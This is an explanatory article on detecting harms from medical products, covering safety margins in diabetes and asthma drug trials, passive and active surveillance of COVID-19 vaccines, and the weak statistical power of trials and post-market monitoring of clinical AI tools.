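The trials also raised suspicions of other harms. Patients on saxagliptin had more hospital admissions for heart failure, and patients on canagliflozin had more amputations. Investigators had not sized the trials to detect either harm, and some of the differences may be due to chance because the trials tested many outcomes. The trial of alogliptin, a drug closely related to saxagliptin, found a similar increase in heart failure, but it was not statistically significant. The FDA noted that the alogliptin trial was shorter and said it could not tell whether more data would have confirmed the increase.

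### Dropping the margins

Ten years of reassuring results led the FDA to ask its advisers whether every new diabetes drug still needed to rule out cardiovascular harm. They voted 10 to 9 in favour of keeping the requirement, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). Most members wanted to replace the two margins with something simpler, and many supported a single margin of 1.5 before approval, which would take about 256 events by the formula above. Some worried that trials built around heart attacks and strokes neglected heart failure and kidney disease.

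In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and dropped its universal margin. The draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug in the main trials before approval, with 1,500 people treated for a year and 500 for two. At least 600 must have cardiovascular disease, 500 must have moderate or severe kidney disease, and 600 must be over 65. Developers may still have to rule out a specified risk if earlier evidence raises concern.

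The new approach covers more kinds of patient, but gives less power to assess cardiovascular harm. If the comparison group is as large as the treated group and patients have one major cardiovascular event per 100 patient-years, the trials would yield about 80 events. Trials of a harmless drug would then have about an 87% chance of ruling out a doubling of risk, but only a 75% chance of ruling out an 80% increase. Waiting for a signal before asking for more data is also risky when the first trials are small. With 18 events, as in the early alogliptin trials, the power to detect a 30% increase in risk is about 8%.

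Eight clean results also don't prove that the next drug will be safe. If each drug had an independent 31% chance of being harmful, there would still be a 5% chance that all eight were harmless. The results came from only three classes of drug, so they are less informative about a new class. The 2008 rule may also have contributed to the clean record by discouraging companies from continuing with drugs they thought might fail. But a drug closely related to several that have passed needs less scrutiny than the first of its kind.

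### Asthma inhalers

The FDA used the same approach to investigate a harm that an earlier trial had detected. Long-acting beta-agonists, such as salmeterol, are inhaled drugs that relax the airways for 12 hours or more. *The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial* (Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2006) reported 13 asthma deaths among 13,176 patients who added salmeterol to their usual treatment, and 3 among 13,179 who added placebo. Many of these patients were not taking an inhaled steroid, which treats the underlying inflammation. Doctors wanted to know whether the drugs were safe when combined with a steroid in a single inhaler.

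In 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers to run four trials in adults and adolescents, each with about 11,700 patients, and a smaller one in children. Patients received either the combination or the steroid alone for 26 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main outcome was a serious asthma event, meaning a hospital stay, the insertion of a breathing tube, or death. The safety margin in the adult trials was 2.0, which requires about 87 events according to the formula. This margin was looser than the one for diabetes drugs, but the trials still needed thousands of patients because serious asthma events are rare.

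Three of the four adult trials and the children's trial finished and met their margin. The fourth adult trial stopped early after its manufacturer withdrew the product from the American market. *Combined Analysis of Asthma Safety Trials of Long-Acting β2-Agonists* (Busse, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) pooled the adult data. Serious asthma events occurred in 119 of 18,004 patients on the combination and 108 of 18,006 on the steroid alone, a relative risk of 1.09 (0.83 to 1.43). The combination also reduced the share of patients who had an asthma attack from 11.7% to 9.8%.

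Both asthma deaths in these trials were in patients taking the combination. Two deaths are too few to compare the treatments, but the upper 95% limit on the death rate is about 4 per 10,000, well below the 10 per 10,000 seen with salmeterol in the earlier trial. The result applies to patients like those in the trials, who had no history of life-threatening asthma. In December 2017 the FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combination inhalers.

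### Money and delay

These trials are expensive. SAVOR-TIMI recorded about 3.5 events per 100 patient-years, and at that rate 122 events take about 3,500 patient-years and 611 take about 17,500. Assuming a round $10,000 per patient-year, a developer would spend $35 million before approval and $175 million in all. GSK could have afforded that for Avandia, which had sales of $3.2 billion in 2006, according to AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions but Most Find Action Moot*. A small company with a modest improvement on an existing drug might abandon the new drug.

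Delaying an effective drug can lead to avoidable deaths. Empagliflozin prevented about seven cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patients a year in its trial, so withholding it for a year from 100,000 similar patients would lead to about 700 more deaths, though nobody knew about this benefit until the trial was done. The two margins were a compromise that let a developer begin selling a drug after ruling out an 80% increase in risk and collect the remaining events later. Patients treated in the meantime bore the risk of a smaller harm that the first trial could have missed. The FDA also thought a well-planned programme need not take longer, as Pink Sheet's *FDA Diabetes Guidance Encourages Enrollment Of Sicker Patients* reported.

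That risk can be large. If 100,000 people with SAVOR-TIMI's event rate took a drug that raised it by 30%, they would have about 1,050 extra heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths each year. At the assumed cost, a full trial would work out to $1,750 for each of those people, and less per person if more people used the drug. If only 2,000 people will ever take a drug, the same trial would need several times that many patients.

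## Monitoring COVID-19 vaccines after approval

The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine enrolled more than 43,000 people in 2020, over twice as many as SAVOR-TIMI, and showed the vaccine's benefit within a few months. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 8 cases of COVID-19 among 17,411 vaccinated people and 162 among 17,511 in the control arm, so the vaccine cut the risk by 95%. Both this vaccine and Moderna's, which also uses messenger RNA (mRNA), sometimes cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in teenage boys and young men. Yet according to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*, the original reports of the two companies' trials mention no myocarditis.

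The Pfizer trial was far too small to detect it. *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress* reports 21,720 people in the vaccine arm, and 51% of the trial's participants were men and 42% were over 55. If the sexes were evenly spread across ages, about 6,400 vaccinated men were 55 or younger. Even if all of them had been 18 to 24, the expected number of cases among them would have been only about a third of one, at the rate later reported for that age group of about 52 cases per million second doses. Detecting the excess with 80% power would have required about 170,000 young men in each arm.

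*An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* reports that heart problems as a whole affected fewer than 0.1% of participants, at similar rates with vaccine and placebo. But 0.1% is 1,000 per million, almost ten times the highest rate of myocarditis in the later American reports, so the comparison offered little reassurance about myocarditis.

### Passive reporting

The United States collects reports of suspected vaccine harms through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the passive system that received the RotaShield reports. Anyone can report any event after vaccination, whether or not the vaccine could plausibly have caused it (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022, *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*). The system covers the whole country and can pick up harms that nobody thought to look for.

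VAERS doesn't record how many doses were given, so researchers need that number from another source to calculate the rate of an adverse event. Some people fall ill by coincidence in the week after an injection, and VAERS has no control group for estimating how many. Doctors and patients also leave many events unreported. In a 2006 review, Hazell and Shakir compared the number of drug reactions reported with the number detected through closer monitoring, and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

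If people report only 6% of cases, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. But reporting rates vary too much for researchers to multiply every count by 17. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national system received reports of 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction. It also cites an Australian study in which staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions. Publicity can also increase reporting without any change in the harm.

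Passive reporting works best for events that are rare without the vaccine, and badly for common ones such as ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) reported 1,781 of these strokes per million person-years in the fourth to sixth weeks after a dose, or about 100 per million people over three weeks. If a vaccine doubled that to 200 and doctors reported 6% of the strokes, VAERS would receive 12 reports per million doses. Anyone comparing those 12 reports with the 100 strokes expected by chance would think the vaccine prevented strokes.

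In August 2025 the FDA began publishing the reports submitted to its equivalent system for drugs daily instead of quarterly. This makes the reports available sooner, but the data still lack a count of the people exposed and a control group.

### Clots after the Janssen vaccine

Researchers can partly make up for the missing control group by estimating how many events would have happened anyway, as CDC did for RotaShield. The basic calculation in this observed-versus-expected analysis is

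expected cases = doses × risk period in years × background rate per person-year

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended a pause in the use of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine. After about 6.8 million doses, they had six reports of patients with both a low platelet count and clots in the veins that drain the brain. All six were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

The two weeks after each of 6.8 million doses add up to about 261,000 person-years. Published background rates for clots in these veins range from about 2 to 16 per million person-years, so about 0.5 to 4 cases would occur by chance, on average, in that time. At the higher rate, there would be six or more cases about a quarter of the time.

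The six cases are much harder to attribute to chance because the patients also had low platelets. In an earlier series of patients with these clots, only about 8% had a low platelet count. The expected number of cases with both conditions is therefore at most about a third of one, and the probability of six or more is below 1 in 500,000. European regulators had already described the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology, so the definition was not chosen to fit these six cases. Defining an event after seeing the cases is usually risky, because a narrow enough definition can make any cluster look extraordinary. Any under-reporting would mean that the true excess was larger.

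By late April, CDC had confirmed 15 cases after about 8 million doses. The rate was 7 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million in older women. The agencies ended the pause and added a warning.

### The Vaccine Safety Datalink

In active surveillance, researchers search the records of a defined population, as in the Mini-Sentinel study of rotavirus vaccines. They know how many people received the vaccine, and they can count illnesses that no doctor connected with it. The CDC runs one such system, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, with several large health plans. For the 2021 analysis, researchers monitored 23 serious outcomes using data updated weekly by eight plans with 10.2 million eligible members. By 26 June 2021, these members had received 11.8 million doses of the mRNA vaccines.

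People who choose vaccination may differ in health from people who refuse it, so the researchers compared vaccinated people with each other. For each calendar day, they compared people who had received a dose 1 to 21 days earlier with similar people whose latest dose was 22 to 42 days earlier. Comparing people on the same day also removed the effects of seasons and of waves of COVID-19. However, a harm lasting six weeks would raise the rate in both groups and could go unnoticed.

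The relative risk of ischaemic stroke was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.08), which rules out an increase of more than about 8%. For heart attacks it was 1.02 (0.89 to 1.18). The intervals for many rarer outcomes were wide. For appendicitis the relative risk was 0.82 (0.73 to 0.93), although there is no obvious reason why a COVID-19 vaccine would prevent it. Chance would produce a result that extreme for at least one of 23 unrelated outcomes only about 3% of the time, so the comparison may still have been somewhat biased.

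Testing the data every week also raises the chance of a false alarm, which reaches about 37% over 100 tests at the 5% level. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test to account for repeated testing, and Datalink researchers used it to monitor earlier vaccines.

Suppose that by a given week researchers expect μ cases from the background rate and observe c. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R, the Poisson model makes the observed count more probable than it would be with a harmless vaccine by a factor of

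Rᶜ × e^(μ − Rμ)

Nobody knows R in advance, so the test uses the value that fits the data best, which is c/μ. This is the "maximised" part of the name. Taking the logarithm gives

log likelihood ratio = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

The ratio is used only when c is larger than μ. Researchers recalculate it each week and declare a signal if it crosses a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that a harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of crossing it at any point in the planned period, however often they look. For monitoring that will end after 5 to 10 expected cases, the threshold is about 3.4. With four cases expected so far, ten observed cases give a ratio of 3.2 and eleven give 4.1, so a signal requires eleven. In a single one-sided test at the 5% level, nine would be enough, so checking every week raises the requirement by two cases.

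The COVID-19 researchers used a regression model, which let them adjust for age, sex and other differences, but they limited false alarms in a similar way. They required a one-sided P value below 0.0048, which kept the false-alarm rate for each outcome below 5% over two years of weekly analyses.

### Finding myocarditis

The first reports of myocarditis came from Israel, which had vaccinated its population early. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* recounts that the health ministry recorded 136 definite or probable cases after two doses of the Pfizer vaccine between December 2020 and May 2021, and that European regulators began a review in April. From April, VAERS received more than a thousand reports of myocarditis and of pericarditis, inflammation of the sac around the heart. On 23 June, CDC presented an assessment of the vaccines' risks and benefits that included these conditions.

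Oster and colleagues later analysed the 1,991 reports of myocarditis that VAERS had received by the end of August. CDC reviewers confirmed that 1,626 met the case definition. The researchers estimated the background rate from 2017–2019 insurance claims. The table compares cases in the week after a dose of the Pfizer vaccine with the number expected in any week, per million doses.

| Group | First dose | Second dose | Expected |
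|---|---|---|---|
| Boys 12–15 | 7.1 | 70.7 | 0.5 |
| Boys 16–17 | 7.3 | 105.9 | 1.3 |
| Men 18–24 | 3.8 | 52.4 | 1.8 |
| Men 50–64 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Girls 16–17 | 0.8 | 11.0 | 0.4 |

Boys of 16 and 17 had about 79 times the expected rate of myocarditis after a second dose. People are more likely to report an illness that begins soon after an injection, which might exaggerate this excess. But this should affect both doses, so it cannot easily explain why these boys had 15 times as many cases after the second dose as after the first. Among patients under 30 with detailed records, 96% went to hospital, and symptoms had cleared by discharge in 87% of those with a known outcome.

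VAERS probably missed many cases. Its 1,626 confirmed cases amount to 0.85 per 100,000 vaccinated people, but *Machine learning-assisted mRNA vaccine pharmacovigilance* cites a rate of 2.13 per 100,000 in an Israeli health organisation. Differences in age and vaccine may explain some of the gap.

The Datalink had better data, but its main analysis in June 2021 found no signal for any outcome. That analysis combined all ages, grouped myocarditis with pericarditis, and counted cases over three weeks. Researchers found an excess of cases when they looked separately at people aged 12 to 39 in the first week after vaccination.

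Combining groups can hide a large increase in risk in one of them. As a simplified example, suppose a vaccine raises young men's risk to ten times the background for a week, and the risk then returns to normal. Over three weeks, their relative risk is (10 + 1 + 1)/3, or 4. If young men account for a tenth of all background cases and nobody else is affected, the relative risk for the whole population is only 1.3. At the Datalink's cut-off, reaching 80% power requires about 30 cases among young men or about 690 among everyone. Researchers who combined all groups would have to wait for about five times as many doses as those who analysed young men separately.

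Moderna's safety database shows how an average can mask differences between groups, as Hammad and colleagues warn. By the end of September 2021, the company had received reports of 0.95 cases of myocarditis or a related condition per 100,000 recipients of its vaccine, compared with an expected 2.12. The ratio of reported to expected cases was 0.45 overall but 3.49 (2.88 to 4.22) for men aged 18 to 24.

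Monitoring has continued with newer versions of the vaccines. In June 2025 the FDA approved updated warnings that include an estimate that males aged 12 to 24 had about 27 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis per million doses of the 2023–24 vaccines in the week after vaccination.

### A stroke signal that faded

On 13 January 2023, the CDC and the FDA announced that the Vaccine Safety Datalink had detected a safety signal for ischaemic stroke in people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated booster. Researchers had counted 130 strokes among about 550,000 people in the first three weeks after vaccination, significantly more than in the following three weeks. The agencies said that other sources, including Medicare records and other countries' monitoring, had not shown an increase. They did not change their advice on vaccination.

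The excess shrank as more data arrived. In 2024, FDA researchers and colleagues published a study of 11,001 Medicare patients who had strokes after an updated booster. They found no significant increase in stroke risk overall, but a small increase in some analyses of people who had received a stronger flu vaccine on the same day. The flu vaccine might have contributed, or the increase might be a false alarm from testing many subgroups.

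Researchers should often expect a signal from a sensitive system to fade. The Datalink's cut-off accounts for repeated looks at one outcome, but not for the number of outcomes. If a harm has a 2% prior probability and the system has 80% power to detect it, a signal raises the probability only to about 25%. A stricter cut-off would prevent some false alarms, but it would also delay the detection of real harms while millions of people were being vaccinated.

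False alarms can also do harm. Older people who read about strokes may refuse a booster that would have protected them, and some may not hear that the signal faded. Publishing early is still better than waiting, because officials who conceal a signal for months will find it hard to persuade people that the next vaccine is safe. The agencies seem to have been right to announce the signal without changing their advice, since the harm was probably not real.

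### When to trust non-randomised evidence

Once COVID-19 vaccines were in general use, people were no longer assigned to them at random, so differences between groups could have causes other than the vaccine. Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, argues that this matters much more for studying benefits than for studying unexpected harms. Doctors give more treatment to patients with a worse outlook, so patients who receive a drug may do worse than others even if it helps them. This is called confounding by indication, and randomisation solves it by breaking the link between a patient's outlook and the treatment. But doctors cannot take a harm into account when prescribing if they cannot predict it. Vandenbroucke's example is a rash after the antibiotic ampicillin in someone who has never taken a similar drug. Records of ordinary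 care can show how often that happens about as reliably as a trial.

Myocarditis fits this argument well, since few teenage boys in early 2021 chose or refused vaccination because of their risk of myocarditis. But the argument is weaker once a harm is known. Hammad and colleagues point out that doctors tend to prescribe drugs like rofecoxib to patients prone to stomach bleeding, which can make the drugs appear to cause bleeding. After a warning about myocarditis, doctors might steer vulnerable patients away from a vaccine, and later studies would underestimate the harm.

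Vandenbroucke also accepts that some choices are too closely tied to health for this kind of study. Vegetarians, for example, differ from other people in education, background and habits, and researchers cannot measure all of those differences. Hormone treatment after the menopause raises a similar difficulty. Qureshi and colleagues note that non-randomised studies suggested the treatment did not harm the heart, but large trials found more cardiovascular events. Non-randomised studies can therefore mislead even about an unintended harm if people's reasons for taking a product are related to their risk of that harm.

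Comparisons of trials with non-randomised studies partly support the argument. *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials* (Golder, Loke and Bland, 2011) is the analysis of 58 meta-analyses that Singh and Loke cite. It divided the odds ratio from trials by the one from non-randomised studies of the same harm, and the average result was 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15). This is good evidence against a large bias in one direction, but errors in opposite directions can also average out to a value near 1. In 36% of the comparisons, the two kinds of study disagreed about whether there was a significant effect. Most of these disagreements could be due to imprecision. In one of them, trials found that hormone treatment increased breast cancer, while non-randomised studies found a decrease.

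A 2006 comparison of large trials with large non-randomised studies was less reassuring, because the two kinds of study gave estimates of the increase in relative risk that differed more than twofold for 7 of 13 harms. Only two of the differences, however, were larger than chance would easily explain. Most of the harms were also predictable, such as bleeding in patients taking drugs that prevent clots, so neither comparison directly tests Vandenbroucke's claim about unexpected harms.

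The 2006 comparison also found a larger absolute excess risk in trials for six of eight harms. For convulsions after two types of whooping cough vaccine, the excess was almost 40 times as large in the trials. Incomplete records are one likely reason, because missing the same share of cases in both groups lowers the excess risk but not the relative risk. Researchers can therefore correctly conclude that a product causes a harm but greatly underestimate how many people it affects.

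When non-randomised studies disagree, enlarging them may not help, because a larger study can repeat the same bias. Vandenbroucke recommends checking a finding with different designs and data. The myocarditis signal appeared in Israeli records, VAERS reports and the Datalink's analysis of younger people, each with different weaknesses. The stroke signal came from one system, and researchers could not confirm it in Medicare records.

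## AI tools in hospitals

Hospitals use AI tools to read scans, warn that patients are getting worse, and suggest diagnoses. When a vaccine harms someone, it causes an illness that researchers can look for in medical records. AI tools mostly do harm through the decisions they influence, as when a tool misses a tumour and the radiologist does too. The patient already had cancer, so the records show only a late diagnosis, with nothing to connect it to the software.

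### What the trials measure

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI in heart care. In 22 of them the AI significantly improved the main outcome, but this was usually a measure of the care process, such as the time taken to read a scan. Only three trials had death, new vascular events or recurrence of disease as their main outcome. There is some evidence that patients benefit. In three trials of tools that analyse images to support doctors' decisions, 3.2% of patients in the AI arms had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 4.3% in the other arms. The pooled relative risk was 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96), though the result was no longer statistically significant if any one trial was left out.

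The evidence about harm is weaker. Half the trials that enrolled patients had 455 or fewer, and median follow-up was six months. A trial of 455 people has at most 14% power to detect a harm that rises from 1% of patients to 2%. Three of the 31 trials set a safety margin. These margins applied to heart measurements, the width of a stented artery and appropriate referrals, not to injuries or deaths.

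Reviews of AI in primary care found similar gaps. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, only 2 of 11 studies had planned structured monitoring of adverse events, and they relied mainly on patients to report side effects. No study reported how often clinicians overrode the AI. In *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, which covers 35 trials, the trial reports consistently lacked information on how investigators identified and analysed the AI's errors, an item on the AI version of the CONSORT checklist. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reaches no conclusion about safety because investigators rarely measured harms such as false alarms and overdiagnosis.

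No one seems to have published a count of how many trials of clinical AI were sized to detect a harm. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, by Kale, Hogg and colleagues, is a plan for a review of errors and harms across such trials. Their early searches suggested that many trial reports don't mention adverse events.

### Breast screening in Sweden

One large trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), did make a possible harm its main outcome. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored the scans of half the women from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. This saves work, but a single radiologist might miss cancers that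 a second would have caught.

The investigators measured this risk by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They set a safety margin of 20% and enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. They could measure the benefits sooner. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites a 44% cut in reading work, which the investigators reported in 2023, and a 29% increase in cancers detected, from another early analysis. The interval cancer result came out in January 2026, three years after the last woman enrolled, because the investigators had to wait up to two years for missed cancers to become apparent.

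*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With those 175 cancers, the trial would have had about a 23% chance of meeting the margin if AI made no difference to the interval cancer rate. For an 80% chance, AI would have had to reduce interval cancers by about 21%, or, if it made no difference, the trial would have needed about 945 interval cancers and more than five times as many women.

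So even a trial of 106,000 women had low power to show that the software was no worse than a second radiologist. It succeeded because the estimate favoured the AI. The result is still reassuring, since an 18% increase would mean only about 3 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result, so false alarms did not increase. But some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms, and learning how many women had unnecessary treatment would require much longer follow-up.

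### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. It checked the officers' notes as they wrote them and gave advice with a green, yellow or red signal.

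The investigators sized the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1% within 14 days. They allowed for 1.5 times as many patients as a simple calculation would require, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes and so provide less information. In the main analysis of 9,347 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% of those treated with the tool and 2.0% of those treated without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08).

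Fourteen patients in the group with the tool went to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the group without it. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have nearly doubled the odds. With the same allowance for clustering, the trial had about 50% power to detect a doubling of these events and 10% power to detect a 30% increase. Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in their abstract, but warn in their discussion that the trial could not detect rare severe harms and that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

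Researchers can get far more events by counting harmful advice instead of injuries. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an earlier study in 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. 67 of these reached the final notes. In 118 consultations, the tool's advice fully removed an existing risk. With this many events, the rate of harmful advice (7.8%) has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But harmful advice is a surrogate endpoint, and the count doesn't measure how many patients the advice hurt.

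Researchers can also gain power by introducing errors deliberately. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases, and systematically biased AI advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explaining the advice did not significantly reduce this loss. Such experiments need few participants because researchers don't have to wait for the AI to make a mistake. The experiments measure how clinicians respond to bad advice, but other studies have to establish how often a tool gives it.

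### Reports and recalls

Most AI tools reach American hospitals without a trial of this kind. Their makers usually need to show the FDA only that a tool is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025. Three had been tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

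Much of the work of detecting harms and benefits from AI tools falls to monitoring after release, but few manufacturers have published plans for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review that found that 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a post-deployment surveillance plan. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had unpublished plans.

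As with vaccines, passive reporting can't provide a rate of harm for devices. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about machine-learning devices, in which 16% of the reports described harm and 4% described near misses. The reports also rarely separate the AI's part from faults in the hardware, the data or the way staff used the device.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for 903 devices in the FDA's database of adverse events and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 of them. Manufacturers had still recalled 22 of those 826 devices, just over half of the 43 recalls in the study. A device with no reports may therefore have a known fault, or it may have hardly any users.

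Wrong outputs are easy to overlook because the device appears to be working normally. A nurse notices at once when an infusion pump stops, but when software gives a low score to a scan that contains a tumour, the cancer may not be found until a year later, at another hospital. Colleagues are likely to treat the case as human error because the radiologist made the final decision. By then the hospital may have no record of the score or of the software version that produced it. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Hardware can break in more ways, but its failures are also easier to see.

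Even very common errors can go unreported. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Outside researchers discovered this by comparing the alerts with patients' records.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Errors of diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted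 for 92% of the recalls, perhaps partly because their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

### How many patients a hospital must check

A hospital could look for errors itself instead of waiting for reports. Suppose a tool detects 90% of cases of a disease, which is its sensitivity, and the hospital wants to know if that has fallen to 85%. Only patients who have the disease provide any information about this. If the hospital treats the original 90% as known exactly, the number of confirmed cases it needs for 80% power is

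n = [1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² / (0.90 − 0.85)²

or about 316. If 2% of patients have the disease, that means checking some 15,800 patients. A hospital that used the tool on 100 patients a day would take more than five months, and over that time the weaker tool would miss about 16 more cases than the original.

The 90% is also an estimate. If it came from a sample the same size as the one taken after the change, the hospital would need 683 cases in each. To detect the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, the hospital would have to check 158,000 people, which would take over four years. If it tested five groups and divided the significance level by five to limit false alarms, each group would need about 461 cases instead of 316.

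Manufacturers may also change the software during that time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had undergone version updates. Cases from before an update may be weak evidence of how the new version performs, so the count may have to start again.

### Missing labels and prevented events

These calculations assume that the hospital has a label for each patient, meaning a confirmed answer on whether the patient had the disease. Labels often arrive late, as with interval cancers, and some never arrive, because doctors order further tests mainly for patients the tool has flagged.

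A failing tool can look better than it is if the hospital doesn't learn of every case it misses. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 85%, so the tool catches 269 of 316 cases and misses 47. If the hospital learns of only a quarter of the missed cases, it will count 269 detected and 12 missed, and record a sensitivity of 96%. Doctors could look for the other missed cases by testing a random sample of the patients the tool cleared, but only about 3 in 1,000 of those patients would have the disease, so the sample would have to be large.

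Tools that predict events have the opposite problem, because they appear less accurate the more often treatment prevents the events they predict. Suppose 100 patients would have a cardiac arrest without extra treatment, and the tool correctly warns of 90. If treatment prevents 36 of those arrests, the hospital records 54 arrests with a warning and 10 without. The tool's sensitivity appears to be 84%, although it is really 90%, and the 36 warnings that led to successful treatment look like false alarms. If engineers retrain the tool on these records, it may learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

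Falling accuracy is hard to interpret. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model used across the US veterans' health system. The share of its warnings that proved correct declined over time. The model may have become less accurate, but better care for the patients it flagged could produce the same pattern.

Randomisation avoids the difficulty, because researchers can compare the number of cardiac arrests with and without the tool and need not decide which warnings were right. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a 2026 protocol, describes a trial that introduces the tool for different groups of patients at different, randomly chosen times. The investigators describe the trial as posing minimal risk and expect any adverse events to result from patients' underlying illness. That expectation could lead them to overlook harm to other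 patients, for example if false alarms draw nurses away from someone the tool has not flagged. Staff can, however, report such disruption to the trial's safety board.

### Testing for changed data and for worse performance

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals run two kinds of statistical test. The first is for changes in the data. A hospital may begin to see older patients or buy a new scanner, a disease may become more common in winter, or new treatments may alter the link between a patient's measurements and the outcome. The second is for worse performance. If M₀ is the tool's accuracy before deployment, M₁ its accuracy now, and τ the largest fall the hospital will tolerate, the null hypothesis is

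M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and the hospital raises an alarm if the data are strong enough to reject it.

Separating the tests is useful because a hospital can check for changes in scans and patients without any labels. It could compare this month's 3,000 patients with last year's without waiting for diagnoses of the 60 or so who have the disease. But with thousands of patients, even trivial changes become statistically significant, and many have no effect on accuracy. Accuracy can also fall while the scans and patients look the same, if the link between measurements and disease has changed, and the hospital needs labels to detect that.

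Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated in certain kinds of patient, since a stable average can hide a decline in one group. They recommend labelling the cases that add the most information, and using methods that limit false alarms when many tests run at once. They acknowledge that power can be low when each patient has many measurements, and that gradual declines are hard to detect. Their framework covers prediction tools but not language models like the one in the Kenyan trial. They leave most causal questions for later work, so the framework doesn't solve the problem of warnings that prevent the events they predict.

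Dolin and colleagues suggest that the performance test can demonstrate sustained performance. But its null hypothesis, like that of an ordinary test for harm, is that nothing is wrong, so a null result based on few labels is weak evidence that performance has been sustained. A hospital could instead require evidence that sensitivity is still above 85%. If the tool's true sensitivity is 90%, the hospital would need about 363 confirmed cases for an 80% chance of showing this, only 15% more than the 316 needed to detect a fall.

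### What regulators require

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Legislators did not write it with AI in mind, and it has no specific requirements for AI devices, according to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Radiology. In a survey by the society, only 29% of radiologists who used AI devices said they were familiar with the rules.

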